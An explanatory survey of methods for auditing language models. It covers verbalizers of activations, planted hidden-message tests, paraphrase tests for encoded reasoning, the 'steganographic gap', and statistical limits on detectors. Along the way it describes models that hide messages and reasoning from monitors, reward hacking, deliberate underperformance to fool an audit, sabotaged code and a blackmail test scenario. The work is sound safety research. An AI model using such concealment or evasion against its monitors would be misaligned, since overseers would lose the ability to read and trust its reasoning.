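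Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from the activations, and had an ordinary model answer the questions from the rebuilt text. The ordinary model's average score was again about 64%. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the input and answering from its own general knowledge. As with the invertible hidden states described earlier, success shows that the activations contain the input but gives little evidence of what the target model does with it.

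A harder test used facts that only the target model had learned. Li and colleagues trained that model on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and games, and gave its activations to verbalizers that had never seen the biographies. Both methods scored 0% on all six kinds of question. The activations may have contained little of this information. In a later version with at most ten possible answers per question, a simple classifier trained on the activations scored only 18% to 38%.

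The reverse experiment, in which only the verbalizer had learned the invented facts, is less ambiguous. A faithful description of the target model's activations could not contain those facts, yet LIT gave the "correct" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question, and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. The activation supplied a name, and the verbalizer added what it knew about that person. All these experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and none tested Anthropic's autoencoders.

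The problem is nonetheless relevant to one of the main results for those autoencoders. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about these errors from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI agent that investigated this model with an autoencoder found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, even without access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, the agent succeeded in less than 3% of attempts. Some explanations named the Oxford study.

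The verbalizer in this test began as a copy of the altered model, so its parameters contained what that model had learned about the study. It could therefore have mentioned the study even if the activation contained nothing about it. This matters to an auditor who wants to know what the model was representing when it wrote a particular answer, but hardly matters to one who wants to know what the model has learned, because the verbalizer's knowledge of the study came from that model.

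Some evidence suggests that the activations contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that text from autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, although it mentioned some of the specific biases. If the verbalizer's memory were enough to explain the mentions, the choice of layer should have mattered less. A more direct control would be to feed activations from an unaltered Claude Haiku 3.5 to the same verbalizer and count how often its output still mentioned the study.

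Using a verbalizer from an unrelated model, which would not share the target's stored knowledge, might also avoid the problem, but it can make the answers much less accurate. When Li and colleagues used LIT to train Ministral 8B, another company's model, to answer questions from Llama's activations, it got at most 20% right on any type of question. A copy of Llama got between 41% and 84% right on the same activations.

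The reconstructor supplies knowledge too. If an explanation mentions only a children's rhyme about a rabbit, the reconstructor, as a copy of the target model, can infer much of what an activation for such a rhyme usually contains. FVE corrects for the simplest guess, since always returning the average activation scores zero, but it still includes everything the reconstructor infers from the topic. To measure what the particular explanation adds, an auditor could give the reconstructor an explanation written for another text on the same topic and see how far FVE falls.

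### Relying on the explanations in an audit

Some of the most important claims in these explanations are also the hardest to check. In safety tests where Claude Opus 4.6 wrote nothing about being tested, explanations sometimes described the situation as an evaluation. The autoencoder flagged 26% of problems from a popular programming benchmark as evaluations, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share for training. Because nobody can look up what the model believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to affect such a belief. They added or subtracted a vector associated with being tested, and they rewrote test questions to look more like ordinary requests. The flags became more or less frequent as expected, although several of the changes after rewriting could have been due to chance.

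These experiments support using the rate of flags to compare situations, but not to measure how strongly the model suspects a test. In one scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, it openly wrote that it might be in a test in more responses than the autoencoder flagged. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the explanations of tokens next to the open statement often did not mention a test. A model may also represent some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into it, in a form that no verbalizer can put into words.

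Anthropic advises reading explanations for their general themes and checking important findings by other methods. In one case, the explanations suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had wrongly inferred that an English-speaking user's first language was Russian. The researchers then searched the training data for a cause and found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with answers still in the original language. That evidence doesn't depend on the explanations being accurate. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

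The length of the explanations limits how much an auditor can read. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to explain, so explaining one activation for every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that tools for inspecting activations are becoming more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on methods that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these methods reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

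## Planting a message and checking whether it can be read back

Nobody can look up what an activation means, but an auditor who plants a message knows exactly what a decoder should find. A planted-message test has four steps:

1. Give one model, the sender, an everyday request, a short message and a rule for hiding it.
2. Let the sender write an answer that fulfils the request and contains the message.
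3. Give another model, the decoder, the request, the answer and the rule, but not the message.
4. Compare the decoder's guess with the message.

Researchers usually report only end-to-end recovery, the share of messages that the decoder recovers. A low share can mean that the sender failed to hide the messages or that the decoder failed to read them. When the share is high, the decoder may have partly guessed some of the messages.

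### Checking the text separately from the decoder

Tailor and colleagues separated these possibilities with a verifier, an ordinary program that is given the planted message and searches the answer for it. The verifier doesn't use the decoder's guess, and it always gives the same result for the same text. They collected 400 answers for each combination of three models and six rules, or 7,200 in all. The models were Claude-Haiku-4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-Flash, and each one decoded its own answers without access to the original message. The messages were phrases of one to four words and at most 20 characters, such as "serene lakes". Two of the rules specified which sentences had to begin with the message's letters. The other four specified how to transform the letters but not how the result should appear in the text.

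The decoders recovered 4,821 messages. The verifier confirmed that 3,861 of these were hidden in the text. Another 14 appeared openly in the answer, so recovering them was not evidence of concealment. The verifier could not find the remaining 946. In another 168 answers, the verifier found a message that the decoder had missed. End-to-end recovery would have counted these as failures, without showing that the sender had put the message in the text.

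Open copying was more common among weaker models. In a larger set of tests with six models and eight rules, Llama 3.1 8B recovered 9.3% of the messages, but most of these (6.8% of all messages) were written out in the answer.

Recovery scores can also understate how well a decoder reads the text, because the sender sometimes encodes the message incorrectly. In 382 answers by GPT-5.4-mini, the prescribed initials did not spell the planted message. The decoder returned the planted message for only 19 of these answers, but for 287 it returned exactly what the initials spelled.

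This matters when an auditor uses planted messages as positive controls for another test. Under the same rule, 337 of GPT-5.4-mini's 400 answers in the main experiment had too few sentences to hold the whole message. A test that found no complete message in them would be right, but an auditor who assumed that the sender had followed instructions would conclude that the test didn't work. It is better to use a verifier to choose the controls, because choosing only answers that the decoder could read would avoid this mistake but favour messages that are easy to find.

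The same separation helps when an auditor tests a countermeasure such as paraphrasing. If recovery falls, the paraphrase may have destroyed the message or only made it harder for this decoder to read.

### Why some decoders miss the message

In the comparison described in the first section, Gemini-3.5-Flash read nearly all of the 158 messages hidden in word lengths, while GPT-5.4-mini and Claude-Haiku-4.5 missed most of them. Gemini-3.5-Flash had written 153 of the texts, so it may have recognised their patterns more easily.

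To find out what the other two models were missing, Tailor and colleagues gave them different kinds of help with 72 of Gemini-3.5-Flash's texts that had patterns in word lengths or initial letters. With the original instructions, Claude-Haiku-4.5 recovered 5 messages and GPT-5.4-mini recovered 16. When they told the models which pattern to look for and where, Claude-Haiku-4.5 did better than GPT-5.4-mini, recovering 57 messages to its 30.

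The researchers then gave each decoder the correct sequence of symbols from the text. GPT-5.4-mini reconstructed all 72 messages, up from 29 when it had to extract the sequences itself, and Claude-Haiku-4.5 reconstructed 56, up from 25. Most of the failures therefore came from extracting the sequence rather than turning it back into words. In one group of 12 texts, neither model extracted the word-length pattern without a mistake, even with instructions.

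An auditor who uses one decoder with one set of instructions may therefore be measuring how well that decoder counts letters. Trying several decoders, with and without an explanation of likely patterns, gives a better idea of what a capable reader could extract. But the explanations in this experiment came from researchers who already knew the messages. An auditor who finds a suspicious text elsewhere would first have to discover the pattern.

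### Patterns that the rules had not specified

At first, the verifier checked for only the most direct ways of following each rule. Under one rule, it could not confirm any of Gemini-3.5-Flash's 400 answers, yet the model recovered 331 of the messages from them. The researchers examined the texts and found regular patterns in the words' lengths and first letters. They added six search procedures for such patterns and applied them systematically to the collection.

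The new procedures reconstructed the planted message in 706 more answers. Gemini-3.5-Flash wrote 675 of them, Claude-Haiku-4.5 wrote 23 and GPT-5.4-mini wrote 8. The reconstruction matched the message exactly in 507 answers and differed only in spaces, punctuation or capital letters in the other 199. The instructions had not specified any of these patterns.

A program that is given the message to look for, and tries several patterns and starting points, might find it by chance. The researchers therefore paired each of 1,500 texts with a message planted in a different text and ran the six procedures again. They found no matches, so the true rate of chance matches is probably below about 0.2%. At that rate, chance would produce about eight matches among the 3,869 answers that the original verifier had not confirmed, far fewer than 706.

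The mismatched pairs also address a weakness in how the researchers developed the procedures. They had chosen the patterns after looking at the same texts, which makes it easier to find meaningless patterns. But a search loose enough to find the right messages by accident should also have found some of the wrong ones. The control doesn't show that the sender deliberately chose a particular pattern, or that the decoder used the same pattern to read the message.

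The additional procedures changed how the models ranked. With the original verifier, Gemini-3.5-Flash came last, with confirmed messages in 42.8% of its answers, and GPT-5.4-mini came first with 49.4%. With the expanded verifier, run on the same texts, Gemini-3.5-Flash came first with 71.0%, while GPT-5.4-mini rose only to 49.8%. A low figure can therefore mean either that a model hides few messages or that it hides them in ways the verifier doesn't cover.

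The expanded verifier could not account for 946 recoveries, so its coverage is still incomplete. Some of these texts may contain patterns that nobody has identified, and others may contain a damaged message that the decoder repaired. Under the two rules about sentence initials, decoders recovered 294 messages even though the letters were not all in their prescribed places. A reader can easily guess the phrase intended by "serene lakez", but a program that requires every letter to match will not detect it.

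### Changing the message

Changing the hidden message while leaving the decoder's instructions alone tests whether the decoder's output depends on the text. Tailor and colleagues did this with 60 answers from which Gemini-3.5-Flash had recovered the message. A model made three edits to each answer. One changed some of the visible wording but kept the hidden message, one replaced the whole message, and one changed a single character of the message.

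The verifier checked that each edited answer contained the intended message. If the message had changed, it also checked that the old one could no longer be reconstructed. Another automated check rated how well the edited answer kept its visible meaning, and the researchers used only edits that scored at least 7 out of 10. The table shows what Gemini-3.5-Flash returned.

| Change to the hidden message | Answers | Original message | New message | Something else |
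|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 59 | – | 1 |
| Whole message replaced | 49 | 0 | 48 | 1 |
| One character changed | 58 | 44 | 4 | 10 |

The edits that kept the message show that small changes in wording did not disrupt the decoding. The full replacements show that the decoder was reading the hidden message, since a decoder that guessed from the request or the topic would not have switched to the new phrase. Replacing a message usually changes more of the text than keeping it does, so the researchers also compared 22 pairs in which the two edits changed the text by similar amounts. In 21 pairs, the decoder returned the old message when the edit kept it and the new message when the edit replaced it.

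When the researchers changed one character, however, the decoder usually still returned the original message. An ordinary recovery test would count these 44 answers as successes. Many of the changes produced misspellings, which the decoder may have corrected. When the researchers changed "media molds us" to "meeia molds us", it returned the correct spelling. When they changed "virtual care here" to "virtual case here", which contains only English words, it returned the new phrase. But it also returned "tolar is clean" without correcting it, so spelling correction can't be the whole explanation. The experiment doesn't show whether the decoder misread the pattern or read it correctly and then changed the result.

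Such repairs make little difference to an auditor who only wants to know whether a secret has leaked, because the decoder still needed the text to get close to the message. They matter more when an auditor wants to know exactly what a text encodes or how many bits it carries. The experiment drew its messages from only 412 different phrases, so a message could carry at most log₂ 412, or about 8.7 bits, however many letters it had. Random strings would make better secrets for this purpose, because a decoder can't repair them from its knowledge of English. An auditor can also get a baseline for the decoder by comparing each guess with a message planted in a different text.

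The corresponding results for the other decoders come from very small samples. Claude-Haiku-4.5 returned the replacement message in two of four cases and GPT-5.4-mini in one of three.

The swap also works when two models develop a code without instructions for one. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) replaced messages between two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with messages written for a different secret. The receiving model followed the replacement in all 160 tests.

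### Hidden messages and hidden reasoning

Zolkowski and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could pass hidden messages but could hide only very simple reasoning. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of 34 models at hiding short number sequences and got 54% of the four-digit ones entirely right. None of five other models reliably hid its reasoning on harder problems. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and other models in July 2026. They found the same gap between hiding messages and hiding reasoning, except that GPT-5.5 could hide its reasoning when the visible task left it many arbitrary choices.

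Hidden reasoning is harder to demonstrate than a hidden message. The model has to write intermediate results into an ordinary-looking answer and then use them to continue the calculation. A verifier can confirm that the results are there, but the model may have worked them out internally and written them down without using them. Schulz and colleagues think this happened in their unsuccessful runs, where models recorded the first few results correctly and the rest no better than chance.

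They therefore compared each model's final answers with those it gave when it had to answer without writing anything first. In the successful case, GPT-5.5 answered 92% of the hidden problems correctly, compared with 46% when it answered immediately. Guessing would have been right half the time.

For models that had learned hidden reasoning through training, the researchers also changed one recorded result and let the model continue. If the error came after the first three or four results, no model returned to the correct sequence. Some carried the error forward, and others wrote results that fitted neither the correct sequence nor the altered one. This suggests the models were using what they had written, although an error they did not make may also have confused them.

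## Comparing what different readers get from the same text

A planted-message test requires the auditor to know the message. In ordinary use, nobody knows whether a model's reasoning contains hidden information or what that information is. But if a code in the reasoning helps the model reach its answers, a reader that can't decode it should get less help from the same text. An auditor can therefore reword the reasoning and check whether it still helps a model as much, or give the same text to two readers, only one of which might be able to decode it.

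### Training on paraphrased reasoning

A model might record an intermediate result by choosing a numbered list instead of a bulleted one, then use that choice a few lines later. Researchers call this encoded reasoning. Early evidence suggested it was uncommon. In 2023, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* concluded that models' gains from written reasoning did not seem to come from information encoded in its particular phrasing. That year, Roger and Greenblatt also hid random bits in a model's answers and measured how many survived a paraphrase. When GPT-3.5 took the user's question into account, its paraphrases removed almost all the hidden bits from answers to mathematics questions, although some bits survived under two of the hiding schemes. This paraphrasing also made the answers measurably worse, even when they contained no hidden message.

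In 2025, Roger used paraphrasing to look for encoded reasoning in an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

1. Collect 10,000 pieces of reasoning that led the model to the right answer on mathematics problems.
2. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase each one, following rules for a standard format and with some randomness in its choice of words.
3. Take the base model, which is Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its training in reasoning, and train one copy on the originals and another on the paraphrases.
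4. Let both copies reason about new problems in the style they have learned, and compare their accuracy.

If the wording had contained an important code, the copy trained on paraphrases would have missed it and should have solved fewer problems. The two copies did almost equally well on a test of 1,500 problems.

This is informative because the model relied on its written reasoning, which raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Roger also trained a smaller model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, which gave it more computation but no useful text. It did no better than a model that answered immediately. So the benefit of written reasoning comes from the content of the text. It remains unclear how much of that content only the model can read.

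### How much a code could have contributed

The paraphrases may have preserved part of a code, so Roger estimated the most that a code could have contributed. Suppose it adds C percentage points to accuracy, and paraphrasing removes at least a fraction f of this contribution. The gap G between the two copies is then at least f × C, so

C ≤ G / f

Roger thought it very likely that paraphrasing had destroyed at least a fifth of any code in the wording, because the paraphrases were visibly more standardised than the originals. With f = 1/5, the code contributes at most five times the gap. Roger put this limit at about 7 points, which implies a gap of about 1.4. Seven points is a small part of the 50 that written reasoning adds. A gap of 5 points would be much more worrying, because a code could then account for 25 points, half the benefit.

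The gap is uncertain because each accuracy, measured on 1,500 problems, has a standard error of about 1 point. If the errors were independent, the upper end of the 95% interval for the gap would be about 4.2 points, and the limit on the code's contribution would rise from 7 to about 21 points. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because both copies attempted the same problems.

The calculation also assumes that a code loses its value in proportion to the damage, but a code that repeats every message several times could lose a fifth of its symbols and still work perfectly. Roger points out that a small amount of readable reasoning might produce most of the 50-point benefit. Comparing the code's contribution with the full 50 points would then understate how much of the remaining reasoning could be encoded.

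Paraphrasing each paragraph as the model writes it, and having the model continue from the paraphrase, can distract the model with unfamiliar text. When Roger asked the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, accuracy fell by 7 points. Training on the paraphrases makes the new style familiar, but Anwar and colleagues point out that the base model may fail to learn a code from a limited number of examples even when the originals contain one. The copy trained on the originals and the copy trained on the paraphrases would then do equally well, even though the original model relied on the code.

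### The test in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has since used this test on new models and published the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. In April 2026, Anwar and colleagues wrote that no other leading developer had publicly reported an evaluation meant to rule out encoded reasoning.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test with 9,000 mathematics transcripts and Claude Sonnet 4 as the paraphraser. The two retrained copies again performed very similarly. Anthropic concludes that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses from its reasoning on mathematics tasks. Although the transcripts came from an earlier version of the model, that version had already completed most of its reward-based training, so a code that developed gradually should have begun to appear.

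Mathematics is a good subject for finding codes that make reasoning more efficient, because developers train models heavily on it and written reasoning helps a great deal. But a model has little reason to conceal its algebra from an overseer, so the result is weaker evidence about codes that a model might use to hide a plan. Anthropic also notes that a model without encoded reasoning may still leave out things a monitor would need to know.

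Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, has a section on how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning, but none devoted to this test. It reports that Mythos 5's reasoning is somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, and contains more jargon. A specialist can read jargon, so it is not a secret code, but it could complicate a paraphrase test. A paraphraser that misunderstood the jargon would damage the reasoning, and the copy trained on the paraphrases would do worse even if the originals contained no code.

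### Codes that survive and content that doesn't

Anwar and colleagues tested how reliably paraphrasing removes a code. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on a variant of the loan task from the first section. In this variant, nationality determines the correct decision, and finances alone predict it only about 70% of the time. The researchers built six codes for putting nationality into the summaries, and with each one the model made the right decision every time.

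They then paraphrased 1,000 summaries for each code with two prompts. The light prompt was adapted from Roger's. The heavy prompt told the paraphraser to disrupt every possible hidden channel, including formatting, word choice and sentence structure. The table shows how often the model still made the right decision.

| How the summary encoded nationality | After light paraphrasing | After heavy paraphrasing |
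|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or sceptical memo with invented risk categories | 100% | 95% |
| Education and occupation presented as strengths or weaknesses | 100% | 100% |

The last two codes are in the summary's meaning, so even a perfect paraphrase would preserve them. The light paraphraser also left the headings and lists mostly intact. The six codes had raised accuracy from about 70% to 100%. For four of them, light paraphrasing removed less than a fifth of that gain, so Roger's estimate of five times the gap would have been too low. However, Roger's assumption covered only codes in wording and layout, and Roger had acknowledged that paraphrasing would miss a code in the meaning.

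Heavy paraphrasing worked better against codes in wording and layout, but it also introduced more factual errors. A model that compared originals with paraphrases judged that 16% of the heavy paraphrases had lost or changed relevant content, against 3% of the light ones. In one, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount, and in another, "12 years" became "a decade and a half". The researchers also paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no code. A model trained on ordinary summaries then rejected only 59% of the applicants it should have rejected, down from 67%. An auditor who saw only this drop could mistake it for evidence of a code.

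As with the rewritten explanations of activations, neither equal nor worse performance after paraphrasing settles whether there was a code. But Anwar and colleagues skipped the retraining step, so their experiment does not show how often the complete test would give the wrong answer. They also planted simple codes and trained a model to read them, whereas codes that arise during training may be less regular and easier to disrupt. Mathematics may also leave less room than loan summaries for a code in the meaning. Equal performance is still useful evidence against a fragile code in the wording, especially if the auditor has checked that the same paraphraser destroys planted codes of that kind.

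### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose keeping the text unchanged and comparing two readers. The receiver may know the code. When an auditor examines a model's reasoning, the receiver is usually the model that wrote it. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. The auditor chooses a task with known answers and measures how much the text helps each reader do it.

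For a reader r, let A_r(task) be the best success rate it can reach from the task alone, and A_r(task, text) the best it can reach when it also has the text. Then

gain_r = A_r(task, text) − A_r(task)

This is a form of usable information, with success at a task in place of the logarithm of a probability. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two gains:

Δ = gain_receiver − gain_sentinel

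Subtracting each reader's own starting level prevents a receiver that is simply better at the task from looking as if it knew a code. Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap:

Δ_norm = Δ / gain_receiver = 1 − gain_sentinel / gain_receiver

A normalised gap of 0 means the text helps both readers equally, and a gap of 1 means it helps only the receiver. The gap has no lower limit, because the sentinel can gain many times as much as the receiver. It is undefined if the receiver gains nothing. If the receiver gains very little, small measurement errors can change the gap greatly, so an auditor should also report both gains.

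For a model's written reasoning, the measurement has five steps:

1. Have the receiver write out its reasoning on many problems, several times for each.
2. Ask the receiver to answer each problem immediately, without seeing any reasoning.
3. Ask it again with one of the written texts, telling it to base its answer on that text and add no steps of its own.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with the sentinel, using the same texts and instructions.
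5. Calculate the two gains, then the gap.

If the text lowers a reader's success rate, the researchers count the gain as zero, because the best strategy would have been to ignore the text.

### The coin-flip experiment

The coin-flip task from the first section shows how the measure behaves when two readers know different parts of a code. Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to say whether a coin ends on heads or tails. The first reasoned in plain language. The second used the code words "Sun" and "Moon". The third could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails.

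In this example, the four-word model is the receiver and the two-word model is the sentinel. Reading the four-word model's reasoning raised the receiver's success rate by 52 percentage points and the sentinel's by 37. The gap is 52 − 37 = 15 points, and the normalised gap is 15/52, or 0.29. The sentinel, which knew half of the code words, got 71% of the receiver's benefit.

With the plain-language model as the sentinel, the normalised gap rose to 0.92, so the sentinel got only about 8% of the benefit. When the two-word model was the receiver and the plain-language model was the sentinel, the gap was 0.70. When each model served as both receiver and sentinel, the gap was close to zero, as it should be.

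The sentinel was missing two code words in both the pair with a gap of 0.29 and the pair with a gap of 0.70. The gaps differ so much because a reader that knows part of a code can get more from the rest of the text than a reader that knows none of it. Counting unknown words would therefore be a poor way to estimate how much a code conceals from a particular reader.

The measure also responds to partial concealment as expected. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-14B served as both readers. The receiver saw its own reasoning as written, while the sentinel saw a version in which the researchers had encrypted a varying share of the words with Rot13, a simple letter-shifting cipher. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were encrypted to 1 when all of them were. The experiment doesn't show how well the measure would find a code that a model had invented, since the researchers themselves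 withheld the readable text from one reader.

### When the readers are badly matched

The same cipher experiment with a weaker sentinel, Qwen2.5-3B, produced negative gaps when few words were encrypted, because the weaker model had more to gain from readable reasoning. For example, if reading the text raises the receiver's success rate from 60% to 90% and the weaker sentinel's from 20% to 80%, the receiver gains 30 points and the sentinel gains 60. The gap is then −30 points and the normalised gap is −1.

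A negative gap of this kind can hide a real code. If a code halved the sentinel's gain, from 60 points to 30, the gap would be zero, and an auditor could conclude that the two readers got the same information. To avoid this, the auditor should first measure the gap on text known to contain no code, where it should be close to zero if the readers are well matched.

A sentinel can also make the gap too large if it can't follow ordinary text that the receiver understands. Anwar and colleagues give an example in which the gap is positive although nobody has encoded anything. The text is an ordinary noisy clue to a yes-or-no answer. One reader uses the clue and is right 69% of the time, while the other is so limited that it always says "yes" and is right half the time.

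Refusals can have the same effect. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher that replaced pairs of letters. The model had to solve programming problems while secretly making its code fail on one input. The auditing task was to recover that input from the reasoning. After training on 6,000 examples, the normalised gap was 0.20 with an ordinary GPT-4.1 as the sentinel and 1.00 with GPT-5, a newer model. A gap of 1.00 would normally mean that the sentinel could not use the text at all. But GPT-5 often returned an empty answer when it saw the cipher, so the gap may reflect refusals more than inability. The researchers suggest that safety training may cause these empty answers. GPT-4.1 may also have had an advantage as a sentinel because it came from the same model family as the receiver.

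A sentinel may do poorly because a text's style is unfamiliar, even if it isn't missing a code. For the six loan-summary codes, Anwar and colleagues trained a sentinel on 1,500 ordinary summaries and compared its success rate directly with that of the model that knew the code, which was right every time. The sentinel's rate was 27 to 52 percentage points lower, so this comparison flagged all six codes, including the two that had survived both kinds of paraphrasing.

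The largest difference, 52 points, was for the code in the headings. The summaries with this code were long and analytical, unlike the short lists the sentinel had trained on, and the sentinel tended to accept every applicant. When the researchers told it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65% and the difference fell to 35 points, so about a third of the original difference came from the unfamiliar style. Rewriting did not help with the sceptical memos, which contained invented concerns about credit history and savings. These concerns misled the sentinel, but the receiver had learned to ignore them.

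Giving the sentinel more time to think can also show whether a text is readable with some effort. When the researchers made sentinels reason for longer about the "Sun" and "Moon" texts, the gap shrank, and the sentinels more often stated what the code words meant. If a gap persists across several capable sentinels given plenty of time, a poor match becomes a less likely explanation. But this doesn't prove that the receiver uses a deliberate code, since the receiver may understand something in the text that all the sentinels miss.

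An auditor can use the same measure to check a paraphraser. Anwar and colleagues trained one to rewrite the coin-flip reasoning of the four-word model, rewarding it for a smaller gap and penalising it when the receiver no longer answered correctly. The paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap by making the text more useful to the sentinel, while the receiver's gain stayed about the same. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the receiver's answers did not achieve this. The result suggests that an auditor who wants a rewrite that reveals what a code means can look for one that raises the sentinel's gain and leaves the receiver's about the same. The size of the gap is not enough to go on, because a paraphraser that destroyed the information for both readers would also shrink it.

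### The gap depends on the task

The same text can have a large gap for one task and almost none for another. When Anwar and colleagues encrypted mathematical reasoning with Rot13, which changes letters but not digits, the gap for predicting the final answer never exceeded about 0.15. A person would find such text nearly unreadable, but the sentinel could often pick out the answer from the numbers and equations. The researchers had therefore written all numbers as words before encrypting them in the earlier cipher experiment.

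They then used the encrypted reasoning for a second task. They had inserted a sentence into half of the texts saying that the model was being evaluated, and readers had to tell which ones. Here the gap rose sharply as more words were encrypted. An auditor who checked only the mathematics answers would have found almost no gap, even though the sentinel could not read statements that an overseer would want to see.

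A text can also contain a code without producing a positive gap, as in the loan-summary experiment from the first section, where the model used tone as a code for nationality. Anwar and colleagues took the trained model as the receiver and an untrained version of it as the sentinel, and measured the gap for two tasks:

| Task | Receiver's success with the summary | Sentinel's success with the summary | Receiver's gain | Normalised gap |
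|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the applicant's nationality | 44% | 46% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Predict the loan decision | 88% | 88% | 11 points | −1.00 |

A normalised gap of −1 means that the sentinel gained twice as much as the receiver, about 22 points compared with 11. Since both reached 88%, the receiver must have started at about 77% and the sentinel at about 66%. The receiver gained less because it was already better at predicting decisions without the summary, so the negative gap doesn't mean that the sentinel understood the summary better.

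Neither model could name the nationality from the summary, although the receiver had learned to choose its tone by nationality. A model can therefore write a code without being able to answer a direct question about what it means. The summaries still carried the information, because English applicants in this dataset were always rejected and Welsh applicants were always accepted. Anyone who knew that rule could turn an 88% accurate prediction of the decision into an 88% accurate guess at the nationality. The gap of zero for nationality shows only that neither model made this connection when asked.

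Anwar and colleagues conclude that this code was not steganographic in their sense, because any capable reader could understand it. Nationality still determined the outcome, so their conclusion would not reassure someone worried about discrimination, but it does mean that an auditor needn't search for a secret key. In an earlier version of the experiment, by Farquhar and colleagues, the model first learned such a public code and then, after much more training, switched to one that gave it an advantage over an untrained reader. Anwar and colleagues could not train long enough to see whether the same would happen, because training became unstable.

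### What the auditor has to control

The comparison requires a text that the auditor can intercept and give to both readers separately. A written chain of reasoning usually qualifies. The auditor must also observe what the readers do with the text without letting them cause real harm. This is easy when the readers answer questions, but harder when they act in the world, because the auditor then needs a realistic simulation.

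The hidden message must also affect the receiver's behavior during the test. If it were an instruction to wait until next month before acting, both readers would behave normally today and the gap would be zero. The gap can also be zero if the test leaves out information the receiver needs to use the message. Suppose a hidden bit determines whether the receiver should follow a later signal or do the opposite. Without the signal, even the receiver can't use the bit to choose the right action. If the auditor includes the signal in the test, the receiver chooses correctly every time, while a sentinel that can't read the bit does no better than chance. Anwar and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that a text can have no gap in one setting and a positive gap once the readers are given one more fact.

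They also prove that no finite list of tasks can catch every message, because someone can always hide a message that is irrelevant to all of them. For example, a codename hidden in a model's reasoning about arithmetic would help neither reader solve the problems. Adding a task never makes evasion easier, because a message that escapes the longer list would also have escaped the shorter one. An auditor should therefore test several tasks that correspond to specific dangers, such as recovering a password or passing a test by cheating. The size of the gap depends on how useful the hidden information is for these tasks, not on how many bits it contains, so a single decisive bit can produce a large gap.

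Even with the right task, the auditor has to get the best performance out of both readers. The definition uses the best success rate each reader could reach, but an experiment measures only the rate each reaches with the chosen prompts. If the prompt suits the receiver better, the measured gap will be too large. If the receiver fails to use a code it could use under another prompt, the measured gap will be too small. Trying several prompts, or training both readers on similar amounts of task data, would reduce this problem.

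A receiver that recognises the audit could also underperform on purpose. To avoid a positive gap, it would have to lower its gain to about the sentinel's level, but ignoring the text completely could look suspicious. Anwar and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels at once, so that the receiver can't easily judge what gain to aim for.

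## Statistical tests of the text and what they cannot detect

Sometimes an auditor has only the text, and cannot control the model that wrote it or observe a receiver. The warden in the prisoners' problem was in this position. The auditor can still test for a hidden message by comparing the text with ordinary text, because hiding one usually changes how often certain words, lengths or patterns occur.

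### A limit on every detector

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a choice between two hypotheses. Let P(x) be the probability of a message x among ordinary messages, and Q(x) its probability among messages with hidden content. Cachin measures the security of a hiding scheme by the relative entropy between the two:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

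where the sum runs over all possible messages. Relative entropy is zero if the two distributions are identical. Suppose ordinary messages use the word "job" half the time and "employment" the other half, while messages with hidden content use "job" 56% of the time and are otherwise the same. The relative entropy is then ½ log₂(0.5/0.56) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.44), or about 0.01 bits per message.

This number limits every possible detector. Let α be the share of ordinary messages that a detector flags, and β the share of messages with hidden content that it misses. Processing a text cannot increase relative entropy, so the detector's yes-or-no answers can't differ more between the two kinds of text than the texts themselves do:

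α log₂(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α) / β) ≤ D(P‖Q)

If a detector raises no false alarms, α is zero and the inequality becomes β ≥ 2^(−D). When D is 0.01 bits per message, such a detector misses at least 99.3% of the messages with hidden content. If the auditor accepts false alarms on 5% of ordinary messages, the detector can catch at most about 8% of the messages with hidden content, compared with 5% for flagging messages at random.

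The auditor does better with many messages from the same sender, because the relative entropies of independent messages add up. Over 500 messages the total is 5 bits, and the lower bound on the chance of missing a sender who hides messages falls to 2^(−5), or about 3%. An actual detector may do much worse than the bound. In the example, an auditor who flags senders with "job" in at least 277 of 500 messages would catch about 62% of those who hide messages and wrongly flag about 1% of innocent senders.

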